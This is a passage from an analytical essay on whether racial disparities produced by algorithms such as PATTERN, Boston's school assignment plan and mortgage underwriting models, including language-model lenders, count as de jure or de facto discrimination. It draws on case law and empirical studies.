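The First Step Act requires officials to separate people by risk, rather than by race as segregation statutes did, and to reduce any disparities "to the greatest extent possible." So the law mandates the tool but doesn't require anyone to treat racial groups differently. PATTERN does treat men and women differently, but the Justice Department chose to do that because the factors that predict reoffending differ by sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar adjustment in COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, on the ground that it made the predictions more accurate.

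Officials learn about the racial disparities from their own studies. But under the Supreme Court's decision on hiring preferences for veterans, knowing about an effect does not amount to intending it, so a constitutional claim would probably fail. Title VI would not help either, because it does not cover the federal government's own prisons. Even though a statute requires the scoring, the racial gap is de facto unless someone traces it to deliberate official action.

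The law professor Margaret Hu thinks this view misses something. Jim Crow laws separated people at the entrance and promised them equal treatment afterwards, under the slogan "separate but equal." In *Algorithmic Jim Crow* (2017), Hu argued that mass immigration and security screening reverses this order, making people "equal but separate." Everyone goes through the same check, and the separation comes at the end, through how officials design the system, read its results and act on them.

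PATTERN fits this description in part. The same items and points apply to every man, yet by the institute's counts Black men made up 33 percent of the men in the two lower general categories and 52 percent of those in the two higher ones. The difference is real but far from the separation in a segregated school system. About 41 percent of Black men were in the lower categories and 38 percent of white men were in the higher ones, and a prisoner can move down by getting older or finishing a program. The Justice Department also publishes the points and error rates, which makes PATTERN much easier to challenge than a secret watchlist. Hu is right that asking everyone the same questions is not enough to show that a system is fair. The comparison with Jim Crow is weaker on intent, because nobody has shown that PATTERN's designers wanted to keep Black prisoners in prison longer.

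### From arrests to scores

Much of the racial gap among men comes from criminal history, which can add as many as 40 points to the score. That is more than any other item can add, and enough on its own for a medium rating. Only 12 percent of Black men were in the lowest criminal history band, compared with 33 percent of white men. These points depend on past sentences, not arrests, but a sentence usually follows an arrest, and whom the police arrest depends partly on where they patrol and whom they stop.

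The label depends on the police more directly. A new arrest counts as reoffending even if prosecutors drop the case, while someone who commits burglaries without getting caught is recorded as not reoffending. Using medical spending to measure illness creates the same kind of problem. Reconviction would be a better label because it leaves out baseless arrests, though it would still miss offenses that the police never looked for. In 2023, the prison bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on data about reconvictions, but in January 2026 GAO found it too soon to tell whether the department could use them.

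Some arrest records come from police departments with a proven history of misconduct. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), by Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford, examined predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. The paper identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed such software while under a government investigation or a court-monitored settlement over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, it found signs in public records that data from the period of misconduct had reached, or might have reached, the software.

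The evidence was strongest in Chicago, where the police fed such data directly into their system. In New Orleans, the authors thought the risk was extremely high but had less direct proof. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court had found that sheriff's deputies profiled Latino drivers, but so little was public about the software that the authors could not properly assess the risk. The authors chose places because of police misconduct there, so the results do not show how common the problem is. They also did not compare the software's forecasts with and without the suspect records, so nobody knows how many would have changed.

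If a city's officers deliberately stopped people because of their race, and its software learned from the resulting arrests, the disparity in the software's scores should be called a "vestige" rather than de facto. It traces back to deliberate official action by the same city, much as Mississippi's minimum test score traced back to its segregated universities.

Proof is difficult because a finding that a department broke the law does not identify which of its arrests were unlawful, and many settlements include no admission of guilt. Findings can also be withdrawn. In May 2025, the Justice Department retracted its findings against six police agencies, including those in Phoenix and Memphis. Courts could respond with a presumption like the one in *Keyes*, requiring a city with proven violations to show that its records are reliable. Such a presumption would be harder to justify for PATTERN.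 Its records come from police agencies all over the country, most of which no court has found to have discriminated, and the prison bureau did not make the arrests. Part of PATTERN's racial gap is probably a vestige of unlawful policing, but nobody knows how much.

### How patrols can confirm their own records

Police data can also mislead without any new misconduct. Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, and people commit 1,000 drug offenses per year in each. Because of an old policy, six patrol teams work in East and four in West. Each team detects 2 percent of the offenses in its district, so the teams make 120 arrests in East and 80 in West.

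If the city assigns teams in proportion to arrests, East keeps six and West keeps four. Next year's arrests will again be 120 and 80, so the old policy will keep looking correct. If the city instead moves one team each year to the district with more arrests, the gap between the districts grows.

| Year | Teams in East | Teams in West | Arrests in East | Arrests in West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 120 | 80 |
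| 2 | 7 | 3 | 140 | 60 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 160 | 40 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 180 | 20 |

By the fourth year, recorded drug crime is nine times as high in East as in West, though the true amounts have never differed. An offense in East now leads to an arrest 18 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in West. Two people who behave the same way, one in East and one in West, will build up different criminal histories. If both later leave federal prison, the one from East is also more likely to count as a reoffender. A tool like PATTERN can pick up this difference without using addresses.

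The example is exaggerated. Victims report many burglaries and assaults, so records of those crimes depend less on patrols, and a heavy police presence may deter some offenses. The loop is most worrying for crimes like drug possession, which police mostly find by looking for them.

### The dispute over unequal reoffending

The main defense of unequal scores is that people in some groups reoffend more often, and an accurate tool has to reflect that. Much of this debate has been about the risk assessment tool COMPAS. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been wrongly rated higher risk. The company behind COMPAS and several statisticians replied that this comparison ignored differences in reoffending rates between the two groups.

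There is a mathematical reason for their answer, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017. For any group,

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here FPR is the false positive rate and *p* is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the share of people rated higher risk who go on to reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who were rated lower risk. If *p* differs between two groups, an imperfect tool cannot have the same FPR, PPV and FNR for both.

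PATTERN's results for men show how much this matters. For white men, *p* is 0.43, PPV is 0.72 and FNR is 0.37, which gives a false positive rate of 19 percent. If Black men had the same PPV and FNR, their higher *p* of 0.50 would raise the rate to about 25 percent. Their actual rate was 41 percent. A higher-risk rating was wrong more often for Black men, and the tool also missed a smaller share of those who did reoffend (23 percent), so more of its errors were false alarms. Some of that shift is to be expected from any tool that gives one group higher scores.

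Differences in reoffending cannot explain all of the racial disparity in scores, however. Black women were rearrested less often than white women, yet PATTERN rated slightly more of them medium or high risk. When Black men have fewer arrests than white men with the same score, the score is too high for them even if arrests accurately reflect reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the score overstates their risk even more.

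*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) makes a more ambitious reply to critics who say that forcing a tool to produce equal results makes it less accurate and puts the public at risk. It argues that this accuracy is measured against arrests, whereas the public cares about crimes. Because arrests are a biased measure of crime, a tool that predicts them less accurately could predict crime better.

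They tested this on the COMPAS data. Black people's risk scores were 12 to 19 percent higher than those of otherwise similar people. Because COMPAS is secret, the researchers trained their own model on the data. Black people were about 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score in the original data, and about 2.7 times as likely under the new model. When the researchers made the model give Black people and others high-risk ratings at nearly equal rates, its accuracy fell by 31 percent for Black people and 4.5 percent for everyone else.

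They then checked the ratings against two years of follow-up records. The article uses "false positive" inconsistently, but on the reading that fits its conclusion, the number of Black people wrongly rated high risk fell from 63 to 2. The number wrongly rated low risk rose from 107 to 250, so total errors among Black people rose from 170 to 252. Showing that this did no harm would require evidence that many of the additional people who were rated low risk and then arrested had not committed serious crimes, and follow-up data on arrests cannot provide it.

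The authors also say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. This claim is hard to accept for violent crime. Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that violent crime is on average five times as common in Black neighborhoods as in white ones, and they trace the difference to segregation and disinvestment. That estimate describes neighborhoods rather than released prisoners, but in the PATTERN study 25 percent of Black men and 13 percent of white men had a new arrest for violence. The case against using arrests as the label is much stronger for minor offenses, where police have more choice about whom to arrest.

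### Evidence that depends on injustice

If part of the gap in reoffending is real and past injustice caused it, is it fair to hold the resulting risk against a prisoner? Loi and colleagues proposed a test for this kind of question in 2025. The first step is to work out why the evidence predicts the outcome, and the second is to decide whether that mechanism is part of an injustice. If it is, the third step is to imagine a similar world without the injustice, and the fourth is to judge whether the evidence would still predict the outcome there.

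The main example compares patrols sent out using past crime records with patrols sent out using cameras spread evenly across the city. Both methods may send officers to the same minority neighborhoods. In a just world, a camera would still show a robbery, but records that predict crime only because segregation concentrated poverty in one place would lose much of their value. Records of past thefts at a busy train station pass the test, because crowds attract pickpockets in any society.

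One objection is that nobody can know what a world without segregation would look like. The paper replies that certainty is unnecessary, and that people can be reasonably confident about some cases, such as whether eyewitnesses would still be useful. This reply works well for eyewitnesses but less well for PATTERN. Youth would probably still predict offending in a just society. Criminal history is much harder to judge, because someone who has robbed two shops may well rob a third, but the record also reflects where police patrolled and what opportunities the person had. The paper acknowledges that the answer depends on why past crimes predict future ones. Its test gives no way to decide how to treat an input that would keep, say, half its predictive value.

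The test also does not distinguish between de jure and de facto discrimination. Evidence can fail it because of either official redlining or private discrimination by landlords, so failing the test would not by itself give a prisoner a constitutional claim.

The paper's most useful point for prisons is its distinction between burdening people and helping them. It urges caution about using evidence that depends on injustice to punish people, but gives an additional reason to use such evidence to support them. The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN for both. A prisoner rated medium or high risk earns fewer credits, but under bureau policy the rating is also one of the factors staff weigh when deciding who gets a program place first. The bureau could keep using the score to allocate program places while giving it less weight in decisions about release, though Congress would have to change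 the rule that reserves the extra credits for minimum- and low-risk prisoners.

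## Boston's school assignment algorithm

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the rules of the algorithm that assigns Boston's children to schools. The algorithm did not learn these rules from past decisions, whereas PATTERN's points came from the records of earlier prisoners. The city adopted the rules in 2013 to give families good schools close to home. About forty years earlier, a federal judge had found that Boston segregated its schools on purpose.

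### From busing to school choice

Massachusetts had no segregation statute, and a 1965 state law told cities to reduce racial imbalance in their schools. In 1972, Black parents sued the Boston School Committee, which runs the city's schools, for segregating them. In *Morgan v. Hennigan* (1974), Judge W. Arthur Garrity Jr. ruled that the committee had intentionally segregated the schools. It had kept Black and white pupils apart through attendance lines, transfer rules and the routes from lower schools to high schools, and it had left white schools overcrowded while nearby Black schools had empty seats. As in Denver, this was de jure segregation without a segregation law. An appeals court unanimously upheld the ruling, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the National Archives.

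Busing began that September, and crowds in South Boston threw stones at buses carrying Black children. Garrity set out a larger plan in his *Memorandum of Decision and Remedial Orders* (1975). Many white families left the school system. In 1987, the appeals court held that Boston had desegregated pupil assignment as far as it could, which ended Garrity's control over assignment. The city then let families choose among the schools in one of three large zones, within limits on each school's racial makeup. In 1999, facing a lawsuit by white families, the School Committee voted to drop race from assignment.

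The zones lasted until 2014. O'Brien and Hill (2020), in *Evaluation of Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Plan*, list the complaints that led to the zones' replacement: unequal access to good schools, long journeys and the cost of the buses.

### How the home-based plan works

Under the new plan, each family gets its own list of schools. The district sorted schools into four tiers by their pupils' scores and progress on state tests, with Tier 1 the best. A child's list includes:

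- the two nearest Tier 1 schools
- the four nearest schools in Tier 1 or 2
- the six nearest schools in Tiers 1 to 3
- every school within a mile of home

One school can satisfy several of these rules. Here is how they would work for an imaginary family with ten schools in its part of the city.

| School | Miles from home | Tier | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 4 | Yes, within a mile |
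| B | 0.8 | 3 | Yes, within a mile |
| C | 1.2 | 4 | No |
| D | 1.3 | 2 | Yes, among the four nearest in Tiers 1 and 2 |
| E | 1.5 | 3 | Yes, among the six nearest in Tiers 1 to 3 |
| F | 1.7 | 2 | Yes, among the four nearest in Tiers 1 and 2 |
| G | 1.9 | 1 | Yes, nearest Tier 1 school |
| H | 2.1 | 2 | Yes, among the four nearest in Tiers 1 and 2 |
| I | 2.3 | 2 | No |
| J | 3.0 | 1 | Yes, second-nearest Tier 1 school |

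The family can also pick schools that take children from the whole city, any school a sibling attends, and certain programs for English learners and children with disabilities. All high schools are citywide, so the plan covers only the younger grades.

Since 2005, Boston has assigned school seats by a method that economists call deferred acceptance. Each family ranks the schools it wants. Each child gets a random lottery number, and some children, such as those with a sibling at the school, have priority over others. Suppose Ash School and Birch School each have one seat left, and Ana, Ben and Cal want them. Ben has the best lottery number, followed by Ana and then Cal, but Cal has a brother at Ash. Ana's first choice is Ash, and the boys' first choice is Birch. The computer provisionally gives Ash to Ana and Birch to Ben. It then tries Cal's second choice, Ash, and gives him Ana's seat because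 he has a brother there. Ana's second choice is Birch, but Ben has a better number, so she goes to her third choice. Because no seat is final until the end, ranking its true favorite first does not hurt a family's chances at its other choices.

This procedure has no label to predict and no weights to fit, so it was not trained on earlier assignments. *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston* explains that the MIT researchers used families' past choices to predict how families would choose under several rival plans. Those predictions helped the city pick a design, but the procedure doesn't use them to assign children to schools. The past affects the results through the inputs, because the lists depend on where families live and which schools have high test scores.

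### What changed for children

The Boston Area Research Initiative, a research center at Northeastern and Harvard universities, evaluated the plan with the district's help. *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy* (O'Brien, Hill and colleagues, 2018) uses records from three years before the change and three years after it, for kindergarten and sixth grade, where the plan began. The researchers could work out what each child's list of schools would have been under the old zones. But they couldn't tell where the child would have been assigned, because nobody knows what a family would have ranked on a different list, so they compared actual assignments before and after the change.

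| | Three zones | Home-based plan |
|---|---|---|
| Schools on the average kindergarten list | 30 | 15 |
| Tier 1 schools on that list | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Average distance to kindergarten | 1.4 miles | 1.15 miles |
| Average distance to sixth grade | 1.8 miles | 1.7 miles |
| Black sixth graders in Tier 4 schools | 13% | 22% |
| Latino sixth graders in Tier 4 schools | 5% | 12% |

The plan shortened trips to school, mostly by removing the longest ones. It did little to create neighborhood schools. The average neighborhood sent its kindergartners to 10 schools instead of 11, and its sixth graders to 9 instead of 8.

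Access to good schools stayed very unequal. The average Black kindergartner had somewhat fewer Tier 1 schools on the list than the average white kindergartner (2.39 compared with 2.98), and had to compete with many more classmates for each seat. To account for this competition, the researchers divided each school's seats by the number of lists it appeared on, so a school with 40 seats on 400 lists counted as 0.1 for each of those children. The total for the Tier 1 schools on a child's list averaged 0.54 for Asian children, 0.40 for white children, 0.31 for Latino children and 0.19 for Black children. Forty-four percent of white kindergartners attended Tier 1 schools, compared with 12 percent of Black kindergartners.

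Integration fell slightly in kindergarten and did not change in sixth grade. Under the new plan, Black and Latino children made up 74 percent of the district's pupils, but the average Black or Latino kindergartner attended a school where those two groups made up 81 percent. That gap of seven points was up from five under the zones.

### How much the algorithm contributed

Most of the gap in school quality predated the plan. O'Brien and colleagues report that no racial group's share in any tier of kindergarten changed by more than five percentage points. They call the disparities a "legacy" of the uneven distribution of good schools, because the mostly Black neighborhoods from Roxbury down to Mattapan had few Tier 1 schools nearby.

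They make the same claim about sixth grade, but the table above contradicts it, since the share of Black sixth graders in Tier 4 schools rose by nine points. The share of all sixth graders in Tier 4 schools also rose, from 7 to 13 percent, so schools that moved down a tier may explain much of the increase. The district also mistakenly built the sixth-grade lists from schools with kindergartens and then deleted any that had no sixth grade. As a result, more than half of the sixth graders in Jamaica Plain and Roslindale, and more than a third in Roxbury, had no Tier 1 school on their lists. Geography didn't make this unavoidable, and the district could have fixed it by running the same formula on schools with a sixth grade.

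Another part of the gap arose because the formula counted schools rather than the children competing for them. In the southern core of the city, which includes Roxbury and Mattapan, the competition measure for Tier 1 and 2 kindergartens barely changed, from 0.48 under the zones to 0.50. In the other parts of the city, it rose from 0.60–0.68 to at least 0.72. On these figures the gap grew, although the researchers warn that the measure does not compare well across the two systems. They recommended rewriting the formula to account for competition.

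The lottery's schedule also mattered. The district holds several rounds and times the first so that parents know the result before private school deposits are due. Under the plan, 85 percent of white kindergartners entered the first round, compared with 64 percent of Black kindergartners. Children who entered that round had a 26 percent chance of a place at a Tier 1 school, compared with 14 percent for those who entered the second. The deadline is neutral and predates the algorithm, but it favors families who already know how the system works.

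The evaluation concludes that no choice system can offer good schools close to home where there are none nearby. This is true, but it does not rule out a system that gives every group an equal share of the good schools. About 23 percent of kindergartners attended a Tier 1 school. Boston could have spread those places more evenly by reserving seats and running longer bus routes, but it had chosen to shorten the routes.

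The tiers may also be a flawed measure of school quality. Test scores partly reflect what children knew when they arrived, so a decent school full of poor children can end up in a low tier. Counting progress as well as scores helps, but some of what the evaluation calls the geography of good schools may instead reflect where poor children live. The district later planned a new framework for judging school quality, to begin in 2017–18, according to Boston Public Schools' *Update on Home-Based Assignment Plan* (2016).

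### Segregation as a root cause

Rashida Richardson, a law professor who also co-wrote the paper on corrupted police records, uses Boston to make a larger argument in *Racial Segregation and The Data-Driven Society* (2022). She holds that segregation is a main cause of biased algorithms and that most discussions of algorithmic bias avoid it. Segregation shapes both the data, including police records, and what developers notice. Most developers are white, and she argues that growing up apart from other groups makes unequal schools and neighborhoods look natural to them.

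Her main example of the second problem is Boston. In her view, the designers had a "fairly myopic understanding" of segregation. They knew that race correlated with location but did not ask why, or how segregation had affected where the good schools were, so they did not see that their approach was futile.

She is right about the result, but her explanation is less convincing. Her evidence for what the designers knew is a remark in a paper about a special lottery for keeping neighbors together, which is different from the home-based lists. The MIT team's simulations compared the rival plans on diversity and equal access to good schools, so the team was not ignoring either. People in Boston also predicted the problem. CommonWealth Magazine's *Report on Boston school assignment plan is troubling* recalls that supporters and opponents alike repeatedly said in 2012 and 2013 that assignment could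 not fix school quality. The city had asked its experts for a better way to hand out the existing seats. Even a team that understood segregation perfectly would have had the same task, unless it refused or persuaded the city to do something else.

That arguably helps Richardson's more important claim, that technical repairs such as audits cannot undo structural inequality. She calls for "transformative justice", which tries to change the conditions behind a harm as well as the harm itself. In Boston, the sixth-grade error and the counting of competition had technical solutions, but fixing both would still have left Mattapan without a Tier 1 school nearby.

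Boston has tried some remedies outside the algorithm. It distributes certain school funds by an index of neighborhood disadvantage that includes crime, poverty and adults' education, according to Northeastern University's *Pursuing Equity in Boston Public Schools*. It is also closing schools as enrollment falls. The Dorchester Reporter's *Boston School Committee votes to close three schools* (2026) reports that the committee voted 6–1 in December 2026 to close three more, the fourth round of closures since 2024. Two are high schools, which the home-based lists do not cover, but the third is an early education center in East Boston. The location of the remaining good schools will probably matter more to families than any adjustment to the formula.

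### Could a court call the result a vestige?

Richardson defines de jure segregation as separation under explicitly race-based laws. By that definition, Boston's schools in 1974 were segregated de facto, since no such law existed. Boston had to desegregate because Garrity used the broader definition from *Keyes*, which includes segregation caused by deliberate official action.

His finding would not help a parent much today. Since the 1987 ruling on pupil assignment, Boston has not had to prove that present imbalance is unconnected to its old violation. A new plaintiff would have to prove either that connection or a new intent to discriminate. *Freeman v. Pitts* makes the connection hard to prove when families have moved, and Boston families have been moving for half a century. Intent looks just as hard to prove, because it is not enough to show that the designers knew their plan might increase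 segregation.

*Fordice*, the Mississippi case, covers policies that survive from the segregated system, but the home-based plan dates from 2013. A plaintiff would do better to challenge the location and condition of the schools, which the School Committee of Garrity's day helped decide. She would then have to trace a school's low tier in 2026 to a decision made before 1974, through decades of new principals, closures and changing test scores. A judge would probably call the segregation de facto, though a historian might find part of that connection convincing.

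The label also limits what Boston may do voluntarily. Like Jefferson County in *Parents Involved*, Boston no longer has a court order that would justify assigning individual children by race, so it has looked for remedies that do not refer to race.

### The exam schools

Boston has three selective public schools known as exam schools, including Boston Latin School. They teach 26.9 percent of the district's students in grades 9 to 12, according to the Boston Municipal Research Bureau's *Secondary Education in Boston* (2026). Garrity reserved 35 percent of their places for Black and Hispanic students. In 1998, the appeals court struck down a later policy that considered race for half of the places. The schools then admitted students from across the city by grades and test scores, and white and Asian students were overrepresented.

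When the pandemic made testing difficult in 2020, the School Committee adopted a one-year plan. It gave a fifth of the places to the students with the best grades citywide and divided the rest among ZIP codes according to how many school-age children lived in each. Within each ZIP code, students competed on grades. In 2021, the committee replaced this plan with a system that sorts the city's neighborhoods into socioeconomic tiers, unrelated to the four tiers of school quality. Students compete only against others in their own tier.

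The Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence, a group of mostly white residents, sued over both plans. In the first case, it had some evidence of racial motives. On the night of the 2020 vote, the committee's chair appeared to mock the names of Asian American speakers, and two other members exchanged hostile text messages about white parents. All three later resigned. But the appeals court refused to block the plan in April 2021, reasoning that a city may prefer neutral criteria that make underrepresented races "less underrepresented", Education Week reported. The same court later ruled for the city, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, partly because the ZIP code plan had ended.

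In its second lawsuit, from July 2025, the coalition says the committee designed the tiers "as a racial proxy" to admit fewer white students, according to WBUR's *Boston parent group again sues over city's exam school admissions policy* (2025). The complaint, Pacific Legal Foundation's *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. Boston School Committee* (2025), argues that such proxies treat children as members of racial groups rather than as individuals. This argument is serious, because few people would call a plan race-neutral if a city used ZIP codes to keep Black children out of its best schools. The city can answer that the tiers treat neighbors alike regardless of race. A white child in a poor neighborhood gets the same help as the Black child next door, while a Black child in a rich neighborhood gets none.

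Judge William Young dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026. According to GBH's *Parents group pledges to fight on after judge dismisses lawsuit* (2026), he did so because he found no "aggregate disparate impact" on white and Asian students under either plan when he compared their share of places with their share of the city's school-age children.

Whether a group counts as harmed depends heavily on that choice of comparison. For example, a group might make up 20 percent of a city's children and 40 percent of the applicants, and its share of places might fall from 45 to 35 percent under a new policy. The group would still be overrepresented compared with all children, but it would now be underrepresented compared with the applicants and would have lost ten percentage points compared with the old policy. Under Young's method, the group would not count as harmed, even if officials had adopted the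 policy to reduce its numbers.

The coalition appealed. In August 2026, community groups representing Black, Latino and Asian families filed a brief defending the policy (Advancing Justice – AAJC, 2026, *US Court of Appeals Brief for Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence*). Two months later, the Supreme Court took a similar case about selective middle school programs in Montgomery County, Maryland. The justices will consider whether challengers must first show that a policy lowered a racial group's enrollment rate relative to its share of applicants (Modan, 2026, *Supreme Court takes case on K-12 admissions policies*). Education experts say the decision could also sharply narrow New York City's options for its own selective high schools (Sundaram, 2026, *Supreme Court case could affect admissions reforms for NYC specialized schools*).

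If the Court decides that wanting to change a school's racial mix is enough reason to strike down a neutral rule, the ruling could threaten integration plans well beyond exam schools. School boards might no longer be able to draw attendance zones with race in mind, which Justice Kennedy would have allowed in *Parents Involved*.

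## Mortgage decisions after redlining

In Boston, past segregation affects school assignment mainly through families' addresses. In mortgage lending, it can also affect decisions through families' finances. A lender's model usually uses an applicant's savings, credit record and the value of the home, which depend partly on whether the applicant's parents and grandparents could get a mortgage. In the 1930s, the federal government began to influence who could get one, and it took race into account.

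### Two agencies and their maps

Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in 1933 to help people who were about to lose their homes. It bought about a million troubled mortgages and gave the borrowers easier terms. Between 1935 and 1940, after making most of its loans, it worked with local real estate agents and lenders to map more than 200 cities. The maps graded each neighborhood by lending risk, from A (green) to D (red). The surveyors recorded residents' race, and Black neighborhoods almost always got a D.

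The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), created in 1934, insured private lenders against losses instead of lending money itself. This insurance let lenders offer long mortgages with small down payments. The FHA's underwriting manual treated racial mixing as a threat to property values, and the agency practiced the redlining that Rothstein describes. The FHA was the agency that denied credit by race, although people now associate redlining with the HOLC's red zones.

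*New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, by Price Fishback and colleagues (2021), compared HOLC and FHA loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. The HOLC lent widely in poor neighborhoods and to Black homeowners. From the beginning, the FHA insured few loans in the neighborhoods where most Black city residents lived. It made these decisions with its own block-by-block data before the HOLC drew its maps, and the maps hardly changed the pattern.

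In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (2021), Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder asked whether the maps harmed neighborhoods in the long run. They looked at areas within a quarter mile of either side of a boundary between two grades. D areas were already poorer than neighboring C areas and getting worse, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Instead, they compared these boundaries with places where neighborhoods had differed in the same way before the maps but the HOLC had not drawn a line. They also studied boundaries that looked almost arbitrary, such as those a surveyor might draw just to close off a shape.

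The redlining maps explained an estimated 15 to 30 percent of the gaps in Black population share and homeownership between areas graded D and neighboring areas graded C from 1950 to 1980, and about 40 percent of the gap in house values. The gap in Black population share grew until about 1970 or 1980 and then shrank.

The research by Fishback and colleagues makes it less clear what these numbers measure. If the FHA was already avoiding the same neighborhoods, it may have caused some of the effect attributed to the maps. The best evidence that the maps had their own effect is another comparison in the Aaronson study. The HOLC generally mapped only cities with more than 40,000 people, while the FHA also worked in smaller ones, and cities just above the cutoff did worse than those just below it. But that comparison covers only fairly small cities and does not show who used the maps or how.

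*The HOLC Maps* (2023), by Fishback and another group of coauthors, found that racial bias in drawing the maps could explain at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the D zones. Earlier discrimination had already pushed most Black families into the poorest neighborhoods.

Which federal agency did the damage matters little to the distinction between de jure and de facto, because the FHA's refusals were deliberate official acts. But a court would also need to know how much of the present gap those acts caused. The Aaronson study offers more than the guesswork Justice Scalia complained about in *Freeman*, since it at least estimates the effect of one cause. However, the estimate is an average over many boundaries, so it cannot show what a particular house would be worth today if the FHA had insured loans on its street in 1940, or whether a particular applicant would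 have inherited anything from its sale.

### How past exclusion becomes an input

A family that could not buy a house in 1950 did not benefit when house prices rose. It had less to pass on, so its grandchildren may have smaller down payments. A family with little savings is also more likely to miss a payment when someone loses a job, which lowers its credit score. Even a family that bought a house may have less home equity to borrow against if home values in its neighborhood fell.

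The past also affects the data a model learns from. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, point out that exclusion left people of color underrepresented in records of loans and homeownership, so a model has fewer examples of how they repay. The legal end of redlining did not close the gap between Black and white homeownership rates, which was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Later events, such as the foreclosures after 2007, must have contributed, so not all of the present gap is a legacy of the 1930s.

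Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants with the same incomes want to buy similar $300,000 homes. The lender does not know anyone's race and approves everyone who has saved at least $30,000. Suppose also that people with the same savings default equally often, whatever their race.

| Savings | Default rate | White applicants | Black applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $15,000 | 12% | 100 | 300 | Reject |
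| $15,000 to $29,999 | 8% | 200 | 300 | Reject |
| $30,000 to $59,999 | 4% | 400 | 300 | Approve |
| $60,000 or more | 2% | 300 | 100 | Approve |

The lender approves 70 percent of the white applicants and 40 percent of the Black applicants. Its rule is accurate in that people with less savings default more often, but most of the people it rejects would have repaid, including 540 Black applicants and 272 white applicants.

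The lender chose the cutoff, but it produced a disparity because the groups' savings already differed. Tracing the savings gap to the FHA would not show that this lender did anything wrong. The disparity is de facto as far as the lender is concerned, though official acts may have caused part of it. Applicants would most naturally claim disparate impact, and the lender would defend its cutoff by citing the default rates.

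### Prices and approvals in practice

The best-known study of algorithmic lenders is *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace. It compared online lenders, which rely mostly on algorithms, with traditional ones. To separate discrimination from risk, the researchers used mortgages that lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two federally controlled companies take on the risk of default and charge for it according to a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to home values. If two borrowers are in the same cell of the grid but pay different interest rates, credit risk should not be the reason.

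In a 2019 version of the study, Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest than comparable borrowers on mortgages to buy homes, or about $237 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. The gap was about 40 percent smaller at online lenders, a figure that became widely known. The final version, from 2022, was less favorable to algorithms. It found similar gaps at online and traditional lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps at online lenders only for some loans insured by the FHA.

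Interest rates are also only part of the price. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called points, for a lower rate. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo (2021) had data on both for FHA-insured loans and found that differences in points offset the racial gaps in rates. Some of the apparent discrimination in studies of rates alone may therefore reflect how borrowers choose to pay. The online lenders are still a useful example because nobody met the borrower. A model could charge some groups more by predicting which borrowers are less likely to shop around.

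Researchers can test language models more directly by giving them two applications that differ only in race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Donald Bowen, McKay Price, Luke Stein and Ke Yang (2025) took real mortgage applications from 2022, varied the race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve the loans and at what interest rate. In their main test, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved equally often. Among applicants with a score of 640, the model approved about 95 percent of white applicants and fewer than 80 percent of Black applicants. Models from three companies showed disparities, though telling the model in the main test to be unbiased removed its approval gap.

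Later results vary with the model and the prompt. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) had models set interest rates for imaginary borrowers and found that racial gaps were generally smaller with a more detailed prompt. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names associated with Black or white people, and found fair outputs but biased internals. Such a model could pass a test of its decisions and still encode a bias that might affect its decisions in another setting.

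Even the direction of the bias varies. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate applicants from 0 to 100 in three kinds of application. In the credit test, every applicant wanted a $10,000 loan and had the same income, debts, savings and credit score of 680. The prompts varied race, sex, age, education and whether the applicant's citizenship was "Western." White men without degrees did worst. A lender could not assume from the earlier findings that a newer model would favor white applicants, so it would have to test the model it uses.

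Bias can also enter before anyone decides on the loan. *MortarBench* (2026) tested AI agents that process mortgage paperwork. In the test, an applicant's bank statement included an added transfer from a named person. Seven models classified transfers from people with English names as foreign 15.7 percent of the time. The rate for non-English names was 58 percentage points higher on average, and the researchers' own agent reduced that difference to 33 points. The transfers were labeled ACH, an American payment network, so the sender's name was weak evidence that the money came from abroad. An applicant with immigrant relatives could face more questions about a gift toward the down payment, even if the lender applied the same rule to everyone in the final decision.

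The law would treat these cases differently from the savings example. A lender commits disparate treatment, whatever its motive, if its model gives different answers to otherwise identical applications because of the applicant's race. The savings rule gives both applications the same answer, so comparing such pairs cannot detect its effect.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

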